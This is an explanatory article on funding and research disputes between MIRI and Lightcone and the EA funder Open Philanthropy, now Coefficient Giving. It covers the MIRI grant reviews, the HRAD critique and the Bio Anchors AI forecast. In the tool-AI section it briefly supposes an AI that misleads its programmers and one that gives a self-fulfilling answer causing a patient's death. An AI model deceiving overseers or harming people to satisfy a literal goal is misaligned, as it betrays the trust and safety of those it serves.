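# Public disputes between rationalist AI safety leaders and effective altruist funders

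## The people, organisations and money involved

The rationalist community grew from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well and on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Its main institutions are the forum LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Lightcone Infrastructure. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and have built their own charities, funds and forums. Both communities came early to the view that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Since 2012, though, leading rationalists have argued in public with the people behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest EA funder of work on that danger. Most of its money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The two sides have disagreed about the quality of research, when powerful AI will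 arrive, cooperation with AI companies, candour in public, and the kinds of work the donors will not fund.

### Where the two communities meet and part

The rationalist leaders and effective altruist funders are hard to separate. When Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, its staff counted the institute as part of the EA community. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, served on the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has a large following among both rationalists and effective altruists, has thanked Habryka for teaching him how grants work and for taking over his evaluation of AI proposals.

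The communities also read each other's forums. MIRI appealed for donations on the EA Forum in 2025 with *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, and a commenter asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over the alternatives. The question is typical of EA because it treats a donation as a choice between competing uses of the same money. Habryka has also posted on the EA Forum, although its *Lightcone Infrastructure* entry now marks his account as deactivated.

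EA donors and rationalist organisations differ most plainly in scope. EA donors compare causes, so Coefficient Giving funds malaria vaccines, campaigns against lead poisoning and better conditions for farm animals as well as AI safety. MIRI works only on AI, and Lightcone works mostly on AI and on the forum where rationalists discuss it. The leaders, at least, also differ in what they expect from AI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote in Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 that he expected the most likely outcomes of AI progress to be "profoundly positive", but that catastrophe was a risk worth paying to prevent. People with these different expectations can fund the same research and still disagree about much else.

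"Effective altruist funder" fairly describes Coefficient Giving's method and history, but describes its staff less accurately. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the movement's goal is "pretty core" to his organisation and that Coefficient Giving funds much of the EA infrastructure. He also said that the EA label "definitely has a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement.

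### MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, co-founded by Yudkowsky. As Open Philanthropy understood its history, the institute spent several years mainly explaining the problem by writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research on "agent foundations", the theory of how a highly reliable artificial agent would reason. It has since changed course again, and in a job notice that circulated in December 2025 it described its work as largely split between communications and technical governance research, which deals with the technical questions that arise when governments try to control AI.

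Malo Bourgon runs the institute. He formally became chief executive in June 2023, when Soares moved from executive director to president. Soares, a former Google software engineer, was the main author of most of the agent foundations agenda. Yudkowsky's title is co-founder. Rob Bensinger, whom MIRI's *Team* page lists under communications, often argues the institute's case online.

Lightcone builds the places where other people publish and meet, and does little research of its own. Habryka wrote in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) that he had founded the LessWrong team in 2017 because he thought a failing website was holding the rationality community back. The team became Lightcone in 2021, with LessWrong as one of several projects. Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and courses.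 According to its *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone needs about $2 million to operate for a year. Its staff also built the website for the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and worked on the site for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy came out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. In *Our Story*, they recall a conversation with Karnofsky about iodised salt as the turning point. Iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability, and iodised salt prevents it cheaply. The couple began to wonder how many other serious problems had cheap solutions. Their joint project with GiveWell took the name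 Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name again, to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the change as part of a plan to advise many donors instead of mainly one. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that for most of its history the organisation had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Its mission and its partnership with Good Ventures stayed the same, but its programmes became funds that other donors can join.

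Those other donors still provide a minority of the money. They supplied about 15 per cent of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and their contribution more than doubled in 2025. The overall total passed $1 billion that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Four present and former staff of Open Philanthropy appear repeatedly in the disputes. Karnofsky led the organisation for most of its first decade and left in April 2024. Berger, a co-founder who had come from GiveWell's research staff, has been chief executive since 2023. Ajeya Cotra wrote the organisation's best-known forecast of advanced AI and managed its grants for technical safety research until 2024. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked there as a senior research analyst and wrote long essays on AI risk.

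### How a grant is made

The arrangement between adviser and donor addresses a problem that Karnofsky described in *Projects, People and Processes*, which is how a few decision-makers can find many opportunities that they understand well enough to feel good about funding. Good Ventures delegated almost all of this work to Open Philanthropy. In *How do we decide what to fund?*, written during its years with Open Philanthropy, the foundation reported that it had no full-time staff. In 2023 it funded $575 million of grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and only about $4 million in other areas of interest to the foundation.

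Open Philanthropy divided the life of a grant into four stages:

1. **Investigation.** A member of staff, often the programme officer for the field, works out a proposal with the possible grantee. There is no standard application form, and the process usually starts with an hour's conversation. It typically lasts one to three months and costs the grantee between two and ten hours.
2. **Conditional approval.** The investigator writes up the case for the grant, and senior leadership decides whether to recommend it. This often takes a week or two, and the grantee normally has no part in it.
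3. **Formal approval.** Open Philanthropy sends its recommendation to an outside funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation. The partner carries out legal checks and then pays or declines. Until it has done so, nobody can promise the grantee the money.
4. **Evaluation.** The investigator asks for news of the work, commonly every six months. When the grant ends, a request for renewal goes through a fresh investigation.

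Refusals at the third stage are very rare. The partners made over 99.5 per cent of the more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, and most of the others failed because the grantee cancelled.

The donors' views enter the process long before their advisers give them anything to sign, so counting only refusals would understate their influence.

A 2016 internal rule, described in Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, required that Karnofsky and Tuna could easily imagine supporting at least 90 per cent of a programme officer's grantmaking if they knew more about it. Up to 10 per cent could go to "discretionary" grants exempt from that rule, after some basic checks. Staff working under such a rule have little reason to develop a proposal that Tuna would dislike. Tuna and Moskovitz also have a say in running the organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*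 says that the company whose staff recommend grants has a four-person board, made up of Tuna as chair, Moskovitz, Berger and Hassenfeld. In 2025 the two donors also covered Open Philanthropy's operating costs. Donors in that position can rule out a whole kind of work in advance, as Good Ventures did in 2024, with little effect on the number of grants refused.

### How much of the field's money this is

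The most recent figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest that Manifund, a smaller grantmaking platform, last updated on 1 November 2026. It puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at $409 million, roughly 72 per cent of the total of about $566 million from funders with a figure for that year. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million.

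These numbers are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder on the list gives to another, and $85 million of the $409 million comes from a Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, Coefficient's share is about two thirds. The digest's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient out of about $1.85 billion, or about 54 per cent. The Coefficient figure again includes other catastrophic risks. On these figures, Coefficient's spending more than doubles but its share falls, mainly because new funders such as the OpenAI Foundation have arrived.

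Many participants in the disputes depend on this money or once did. MIRI and Lightcone have both received grants from Open Philanthropy. Buck Shlegeris, who often comments on the disputes, heads Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Smith reported that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025.

Moskovitz now also funds the field without going through Coefficient's staff. In 2026 he joined Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund lists Moskovitz as the source of $29 million of the $63 million in the fund's main round. He is also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a scheme Habryka announced in July 2026, in which part-time evaluators advise donors on grants. The evaluators include Habryka, Yudkowsky, Soares and Alexander, so some of Coefficient's best-known critics now help decide where some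 of Moskovitz's money goes.

### Two kinds of independence

Intellectual independence means forming and stating views without adjusting them to a funder's, while financial independence means being able to carry on if a given funder withdraws. A research group that got 70 per cent of its budget from one foundation and published a harsh critique of that foundation's forecasts would show intellectual independence, at least on forecasts, but it would still have to dismiss staff if the foundation stopped paying. If the same group had an endowment, but its researchers toned down the critique because they hoped to work at the foundation one day, it would be financially independent but not intellectually independent.

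The size of a funder does not show whether its grantees are financially or intellectually independent. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the degree to which grantees rely on a funder is a better test of financial dependence than the number of grantmakers in a field. Intellectual independence is harder to observe, because criticism that people decide not to publish leaves no record, and people inside one movement can quarrel fiercely while sharing most of their assumptions. Rationalist leaders have openly criticised Open Philanthropy and its donors for more than a decade, often by name. It is unclear whether this shows that their institutions are independent of effective altruism in either sense.

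## How Open Philanthropy reviewed and funded MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.6 million in general support for MIRI between 2016 and 2020, although its staff wrote more than once that they doubted the value of MIRI's research. The argument behind those grants began earlier, when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute and Karnofsky worked at GiveWell.

### Karnofsky's 2012 essay

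GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks, but that the Singularity Institute did not look like a strong opportunity for a donor. Two years later, Karnofsky explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted the essay on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it, and argued that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating.

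The institute believed someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It thought such a machine would probably try to maximise a utility function, a formal measure of how good each outcome is, and that nobody would be able to stop it. It therefore believed people needed a theory of how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably consistent with what humans want, before anyone built an AGI.

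Karnofsky doubted that such a theory could make the machine safe. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for a Friendly design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if somebody switched the machine on. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would not matter. Specialised software might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in advance would be useless.

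Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute ignored "tool AI" and promoted a more dangerous design by laying the groundwork for Friendly agents. He described a tool as a program that calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then shows the result to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" makes the same calculation but also carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of AGI. He also argued that a tool has no wants and therefore no reason to deceive its user, and that people could even ask it for help with the safety problem.

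The rest of the essay was about the institute as an organisation. Karnofsky saw few impressive endorsements, few achievements that outsiders could check, and no good evidence for the superior rationality that its supporters seemed to claim. It also bothered him that the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

Yudkowsky answered only the argument about tools. He thought the phrase "show the user a plan" hid most of the difficulty. A machine that solves hard problems cannot check every possible plan, so its search method partly determines which plans it finds. It must then explain a plan that the user may be unable to verify. If programmers instruct it to give accurate predictions, it may pick a prediction that comes true because it was made. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter: a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease,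 and the machine answers that he will certainly die soon. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky argued that spotting such failures in a tool would take almost the same skills as spotting them in an agent, so the institute's work would keep its value even if Karnofsky were right about tools. He also denied that the institute had been negligent, saying that tool AI had not been the obvious answer for John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or other well-known AI researchers either, and that plenty of software, such as trading programs, acts without human approval.

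Yudkowsky made a good case that safe tools are hard to build, but he had less of an answer to the complaint that the institute had never published its reasons. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director at the time, largely accepted that complaint. After reading a draft, he told Karnofsky that the objections were either correct, especially about past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes. He and Karnofsky later agreed that some of their remaining differences were ultimately about "Pascal's Mugging", the puzzle of whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should decide what a person does.

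Karnofsky's side also changed its views. Open Philanthropy later acknowledged that its conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to make AI risk a focus area.

### The 2016 review

By 2016 MIRI was doing mathematical research full time, and Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund it. Few people outside MIRI felt able to judge the work, so Nick Beckstead, the main investigator, and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, organised an unusually thorough review. Dewey alone spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

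MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour newer staff, partly to learn what one more recruit might contribute. Four of the five dealt with "logical uncertainty", or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Before anyone computes the trillionth digit of pi, for example, it seems sensible to give the digit 7 a probability of one in ten, but standard probability theory treats the answer as already settled. The other paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about systems that reason reliably about computations like their own.

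Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. (Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) Two of the advisers read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and sent each paper to one or two of them. MIRI had not yet written up its fifth result, on "logical induction", and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after MIRI presented it to them.

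Staff and advisers then spent a day discussing how relevant the research was to the dangers of advanced AI and how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This judgement is relevant to Yudkowsky's later claim that forecasts determined MIRI's chances of funding.

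Most reviewers found MIRI's progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared all the work it had reviewed to the output of "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" over one to three years.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician in the EA community who donated to MIRI that year, called this comparison "bemusingly unfair". He thought MIRI's main achievement was to state new problems precisely, and that once that was done, the theorems might well be easy. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had considered this too. He quoted one who had asked why the properties MIRI was studying were the right ones and complained that the paper ignored how much computation was needed. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the reviewers had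 considered theory-building as well as the difficulty of the proofs.

Soares had told Beckstead in advance that he gave one paper an 8 per cent chance of impressing outside reviewers and another a 20 per cent chance. He agreed that both results were easy to prove. MIRI had included them because they showed two approaches to logical uncertainty that were hard to reconcile, and separating the two had helped its researchers reach logical induction. He blamed the misunderstanding partly on his own failure to explain himself to Open Philanthropy.

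A critic on the EA Forum thought this explanation made matters worse. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent 100 hours on its ideas, and the critic asked how MIRI could persuade the wider field of AI if it could not convince him.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered a much larger grant of about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Staff saw a case for any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The size of the grant was therefore partly a message to other donors. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the award to August 2016.

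Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI some money partly because the reviewers might be wrong. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If he was right, the money could matter a great deal, because traditional funders were unlikely to step in. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on value alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values. It hoped that MIRI's new machine-learning agenda would go better, and it thought MIRI deserved something for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. It also counted MIRI's closeness to effective altruist values in MIRI's favour.

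Besides their reservations about the mathematics, Open Philanthropy staff believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. They also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and little experience with machine learning.

It is unclear how other donors interpreted the grant. MIRI's fundraiser that autumn raised $589,248, short of its basic target of $750,000, though gifts in November and December made up the difference. Soares worried that donors might have read the grant as a hint to give less, but he had no evidence that this caused the shortfall. Despite the verdict, Beckstead and Dewey of Open Philanthropy listed MIRI among ten "reasonably strong options" for individual donors that winter. Muehlhauser, who by then also worked at Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI his own money and shared many of Cotton-Barratt's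 reservations about the review.

### Dewey's critique of "highly reliable agent design"

Open Philanthropy said little in its 2016 decision about why it thought MIRI's agenda was unpromising. In 2017, Dewey gave his own reasons in an EA Forum post about "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), the part of the agent foundations agenda aimed at a full theory, built on clear principles, of how an AI should reason and choose. HRAD includes work on logical uncertainty and on how an agent should choose when others can copy it or predict what it will do.

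After many conversations with MIRI, Dewey still had trouble stating its case for HRAD crisply. The version he found most convincing went like this:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and after some point people may be unable to intervene.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to produce an AI whose aims conflict catastrophically with people's.
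4. Researchers should therefore start by working out such an account.

Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that HRAD would supply what was missing. He found no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, came close to the kind of theory MIRI wanted, yet nobody seemed to have applied it to real systems. HRAD also had fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would expect of a very promising idea.

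Dewey preferred an approach that drew heavily on Christiano's writing, in which researchers train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He argued that such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. It would not need to copy human judgement perfectly, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to work out that users do not want to be killed, and the system could check with them when it was unsure. Dewey admitted that these arguments were loose and that researchers had done little work on the idea.

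He gave HRAD about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it reached maturity and they did little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after taking the alternatives into account.

Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but corrected the point about minor mistakes, saying he meant early design choices that look small and are hard to undo. For example, the designers of the C programming language decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He thought a serious flaw was more likely to leave a careful team stuck than to end in catastrophe. The team might be unable to build AGI at all, or might see that its system was misaligned but not how to fix it in time. He also thought AIXI was a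 poor test of basic theory, because it mostly combined ideas that the field already had. He considered the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better comparisons, because later researchers had learned from them which tools to use.

Dewey then asked which particular failures HRAD was supposed to prevent. MIRI answered that it had many predictable failures in mind, such as an AI learning to mislead its programmers, but that a better general understanding of reasoning would help with many of them at once. Research problems usually did not correspond one-to-one with dangers. This is a coherent reason to do basic research, but it gives a funder very little to check while the work is under way.

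MIRI's defenders can also object that the people judging HRAD shared a machine-learning outlook. Open Philanthropy reported that its staff and advisers had an intuition that safety work should stay close to cutting-edge AI research. Soares thought alignment was unlikely without methods more principled than the machine learning of the time, so the two sides disagreed about that premise before the reviewers read any papers.

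Dewey took a version of this worry seriously. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a real advance in philosophy, and that few professional philosophers had taken it up because of social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain the reception of HRAD as a whole in the same way. The reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised one of them, and AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, which is decent evidence that the reviewers were not simply prejudiced against MIRI. It is weaker evidence that they were right about where advanced AI would come from.

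Despite his criticism, he considered a 10 per cent chance enough to be "excited to support at least some HRAD work", particularly since few others would fund it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether HRAD mattered, and was ambivalent about using Good Ventures' money to expand it.

### The later grants

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI anyway. In October 2017 it recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and it later raised its funding twice more.

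| Award date | Amount | Term | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year, renewal likely | Value in MIRI despite strong reservations about its research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive outside review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including money added that November | Two years | Much the same pros and cons; a committee set the amount |
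| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons; a committee set the amount |

The 2017 increase owed a lot to one anonymous reader. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for giving reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone has settled them. The advisers' opinions on balance still left staff sceptical. But staff now had more confidence that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". They also worried less about the signal, because by then they had made several more grants in the field. (Another 2017 grant, to OpenAI, became a dispute of its own.)

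When a commenter on the EA Forum asked about the criteria for the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Outsiders therefore could not judge the main new evidence themselves. The critic who had doubted that MIRI could win over the field accepted the result. He had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable, and when he lost, Shulman directed the money to MIRI.

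Open Philanthropy gave even less explanation for the two later grants. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) attributes the amount to the combined judgements of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, and Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 grant the same way. Neither explanation mentions the in-depth reassessment that staff had expected to make two years after the first grant.

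Open Philanthropy funded MIRI's research while publicly doubting it, so MIRI did not have to win the argument to keep its funding. MIRI's staff continued to defend HRAD against the people who advised on their funding, and the funding grew. This is good evidence that MIRI was intellectually independent of Open Philanthropy in these years, at least on research.

MIRI was becoming more financially dependent on Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI reported that the funder might give more if other donors gave enough to keep its share from passing half. In 2020 MIRI expected the new grant and the rest of the previous one to provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2020).

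Open Philanthropy had planned for Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform BitMEX, to fund $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, but dropped the arrangement after prosecutors charged him. Open Philanthropy explained in an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019) that Moskovitz and Tuna had supplied all the money for the affected grants, and MIRI still received the full amount.

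Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work. It gave another $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate project on strategic questions about AI. The February 2020 award is the latest to MIRI listed on Open Philanthropy's pages for these grants.

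## The dispute over the biological anchors forecast

Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI's research depended partly on how soon transformative AI might arrive. In 2020 it released a draft report by Ajeya Cotra on when AI might change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra based her estimate on the computation involved in brains, childhood and evolution, and the report became known as "Bio Anchors". Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 that no method of this kind could work and that her dates were probably too late. In a 2025 post, he discussed whether the forecast had also changed Open Philanthropy's grants.

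### How the model produces a date

Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative AI system. Her report runs to 169 pages, but as Alexander explained in *Biological Anchors* (2022), the method comes down to a few steps:

1. Estimate how many operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) it would take to train the system with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that number each year, because researchers find more efficient algorithms.
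3. Estimate how many operations the best-funded AI project could buy each year, given falling prices and growing budgets.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount catches up with the required amount.

Cotra started with the brain. Joe Carlsmith had recently estimated that it does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to perhaps one operation, which gives 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range. After comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, Cotra assumed that engineers would do about ten times worse than nature, so her human-level system would need 10¹⁶ operations a second.

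A Japanese supercomputer could already do ten times that. The obstacle was training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Cotra assumed that a system of this size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3. The trend in earlier systems implied that training it would take 10³⁰ operations multiplied by a factor for the "horizon", or how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. This might be a second for playing a slot machine or ten years for founding a company. Nobody knew which horizon a transformative system would need, so Cotra used three. She also tried three ways of estimating the computation needed for training that did not start from the size of an adult brain.

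| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
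| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome, and a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since they first appeared | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

These are rounded central values, and Cotra put a wide range around each. The lifetime figure comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ operations a second by the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up. She gave it little weight. It is only about ten times what GPT-3 took to train, and a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. For evolution, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ operations a second for each animal, which is about right for a nematode worm. (Alexander later gave this anchor as 10⁴⁵, but the three factors multiply to 10⁴¹.)

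The weights add up to 90 per cent. According to a commenter on the forecast, Cotra reserved the other 10 per cent for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

### How one parameter moves the date

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every two to three years. The halving time matters a great deal because its effect compounds. Suppose training takes 3 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 methods. If the requirement halves every two years, ten halvings will reduce it to about 3 × 10³¹ operations by 2040. If it halves every year, it will reach that level in 2030.

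The forecast date also depends on how much computation a project can afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. Cotra expected the price to halve every two and a half years, and the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. With these round numbers, a project *t* years after 2020 can buy about 10²⁶ × 2^(0.9*t* − 2.5) operations. The requirement in the same year is 3 × 10³⁴ × 2^(−*t*/*h*) operations, where *h* is the number of years the requirement takes to halve. The two amounts are equal in about 2042 if *h* is two, and in about 2036 if *h* is one.

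Cotra made this kind of calculation with a probability distribution for each anchor, and capped the budget at 1 per cent of national income. Combining the results, she estimated a 10 per cent chance that training would be affordable by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Alexander changed her assumptions in the spreadsheet that came with the report. He altered the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed economic growth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up the improvement in algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes made little difference. But he had made algorithms improve faster while making computation harder to afford. These changes partly offset each other, so the test could not show how much the forecast depended on algorithms alone.

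### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that Open Philanthropy should discard the whole calculation. He wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation, first with earlier forecasters and then with a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky's main precedent is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who published *Mind Children* in 1988. Moravec studied the retina and estimated from it that the brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would match this by 2010, and they did in 2008. Yudkowsky reads him as also expecting human-level AI at about that time, which did not happen. Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2001 with a higher figure for the brain. In about 2006, someone on the internet added up all the computation in evolution, got about 10⁴³ operations, and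 decided that AGI was a long way off. That person believed Moravec had picked the wrong biological quantity. Yudkowsky thought Cotra was making the same mistake with a third quantity, the computation needed to train a brain-sized network.

In 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human control. Luke Muehlhauser read a draft of Yudkowsky's essay and thought he should acknowledge this failed forecast. Yudkowsky did, but objected to the idea that nobody could do better than he had at 19.

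The history alone would not prove much, since a later forecaster can correct an earlier one's error. Yudkowsky's deeper argument is that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, and that forecasters have good graphs only of the first. He compared this to his joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing what IQ is needed today.

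He also denied that anyone can learn much about the missing quantities from the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. People can see that this is absurd because they know roughly how brains and chips use energy. They do not know how brains use computation, or how the first AGI will, and Yudkowsky argued that this ignorance is no reason to expect the two to use similar amounts.

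Yudkowsky pointed to one difference between brains and chips that he considered obvious. Nerve cells rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can carry out billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow processors working side by side, but the reverse is not always possible. Yudkowsky was therefore confident that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses, though not about when anyone would have that skill.

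Cotra had allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that the computing requirement would halve every few years. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong picture of progress and tested it against the past. At her rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. A team with the methods of 2006 and 50 times as much computing power should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021. Yet in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra computing power did not help them much. An early winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged 107 separate models. Yudkowsky thought this was because nobody then had a standard way to turn much more computation into one much better model.

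Yudkowsky also did not think that Cotra's wide ranges and multiple anchors made her forecast reliable. In his view, a long report full of alternative calculations and caveats makes readers trust a bad estimate more, and the right response to that much uncertainty was to start again.

### Why he thought the dates were too late

Yudkowsky had his Open Philanthropy character object that if the calculation is worthless, it is hard to see how anyone can know which way it is wrong. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this, then separated two claims, that the biological estimate would reveal very little about the date of AGI, and that his own picture of AI happened to imply that it would come sooner than Cotra expected.

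Yudkowsky argued that researchers look for the cheapest and fastest route to AGI. Cotra had described one expensive route, and he thought three decades was long enough for a heavily studied field to find a better one. If deep learning did produce AGI, he expected it to do so quickly, before another method replaced it. In both cases, he expected the median date for AGI to fall well before 2050.

Yudkowsky added an argument for readers who insisted on using biology. Blind evolution needs a very large amount of computation to find a mind, while running a single brain needs far less. He argued that as people learn more, the computation needed to build AGI should fall from the first figure towards the second. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, had already brought the estimate about ten orders of magnitude below evolution's. He expected further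 reductions but did not recommend using them to calculate a date.

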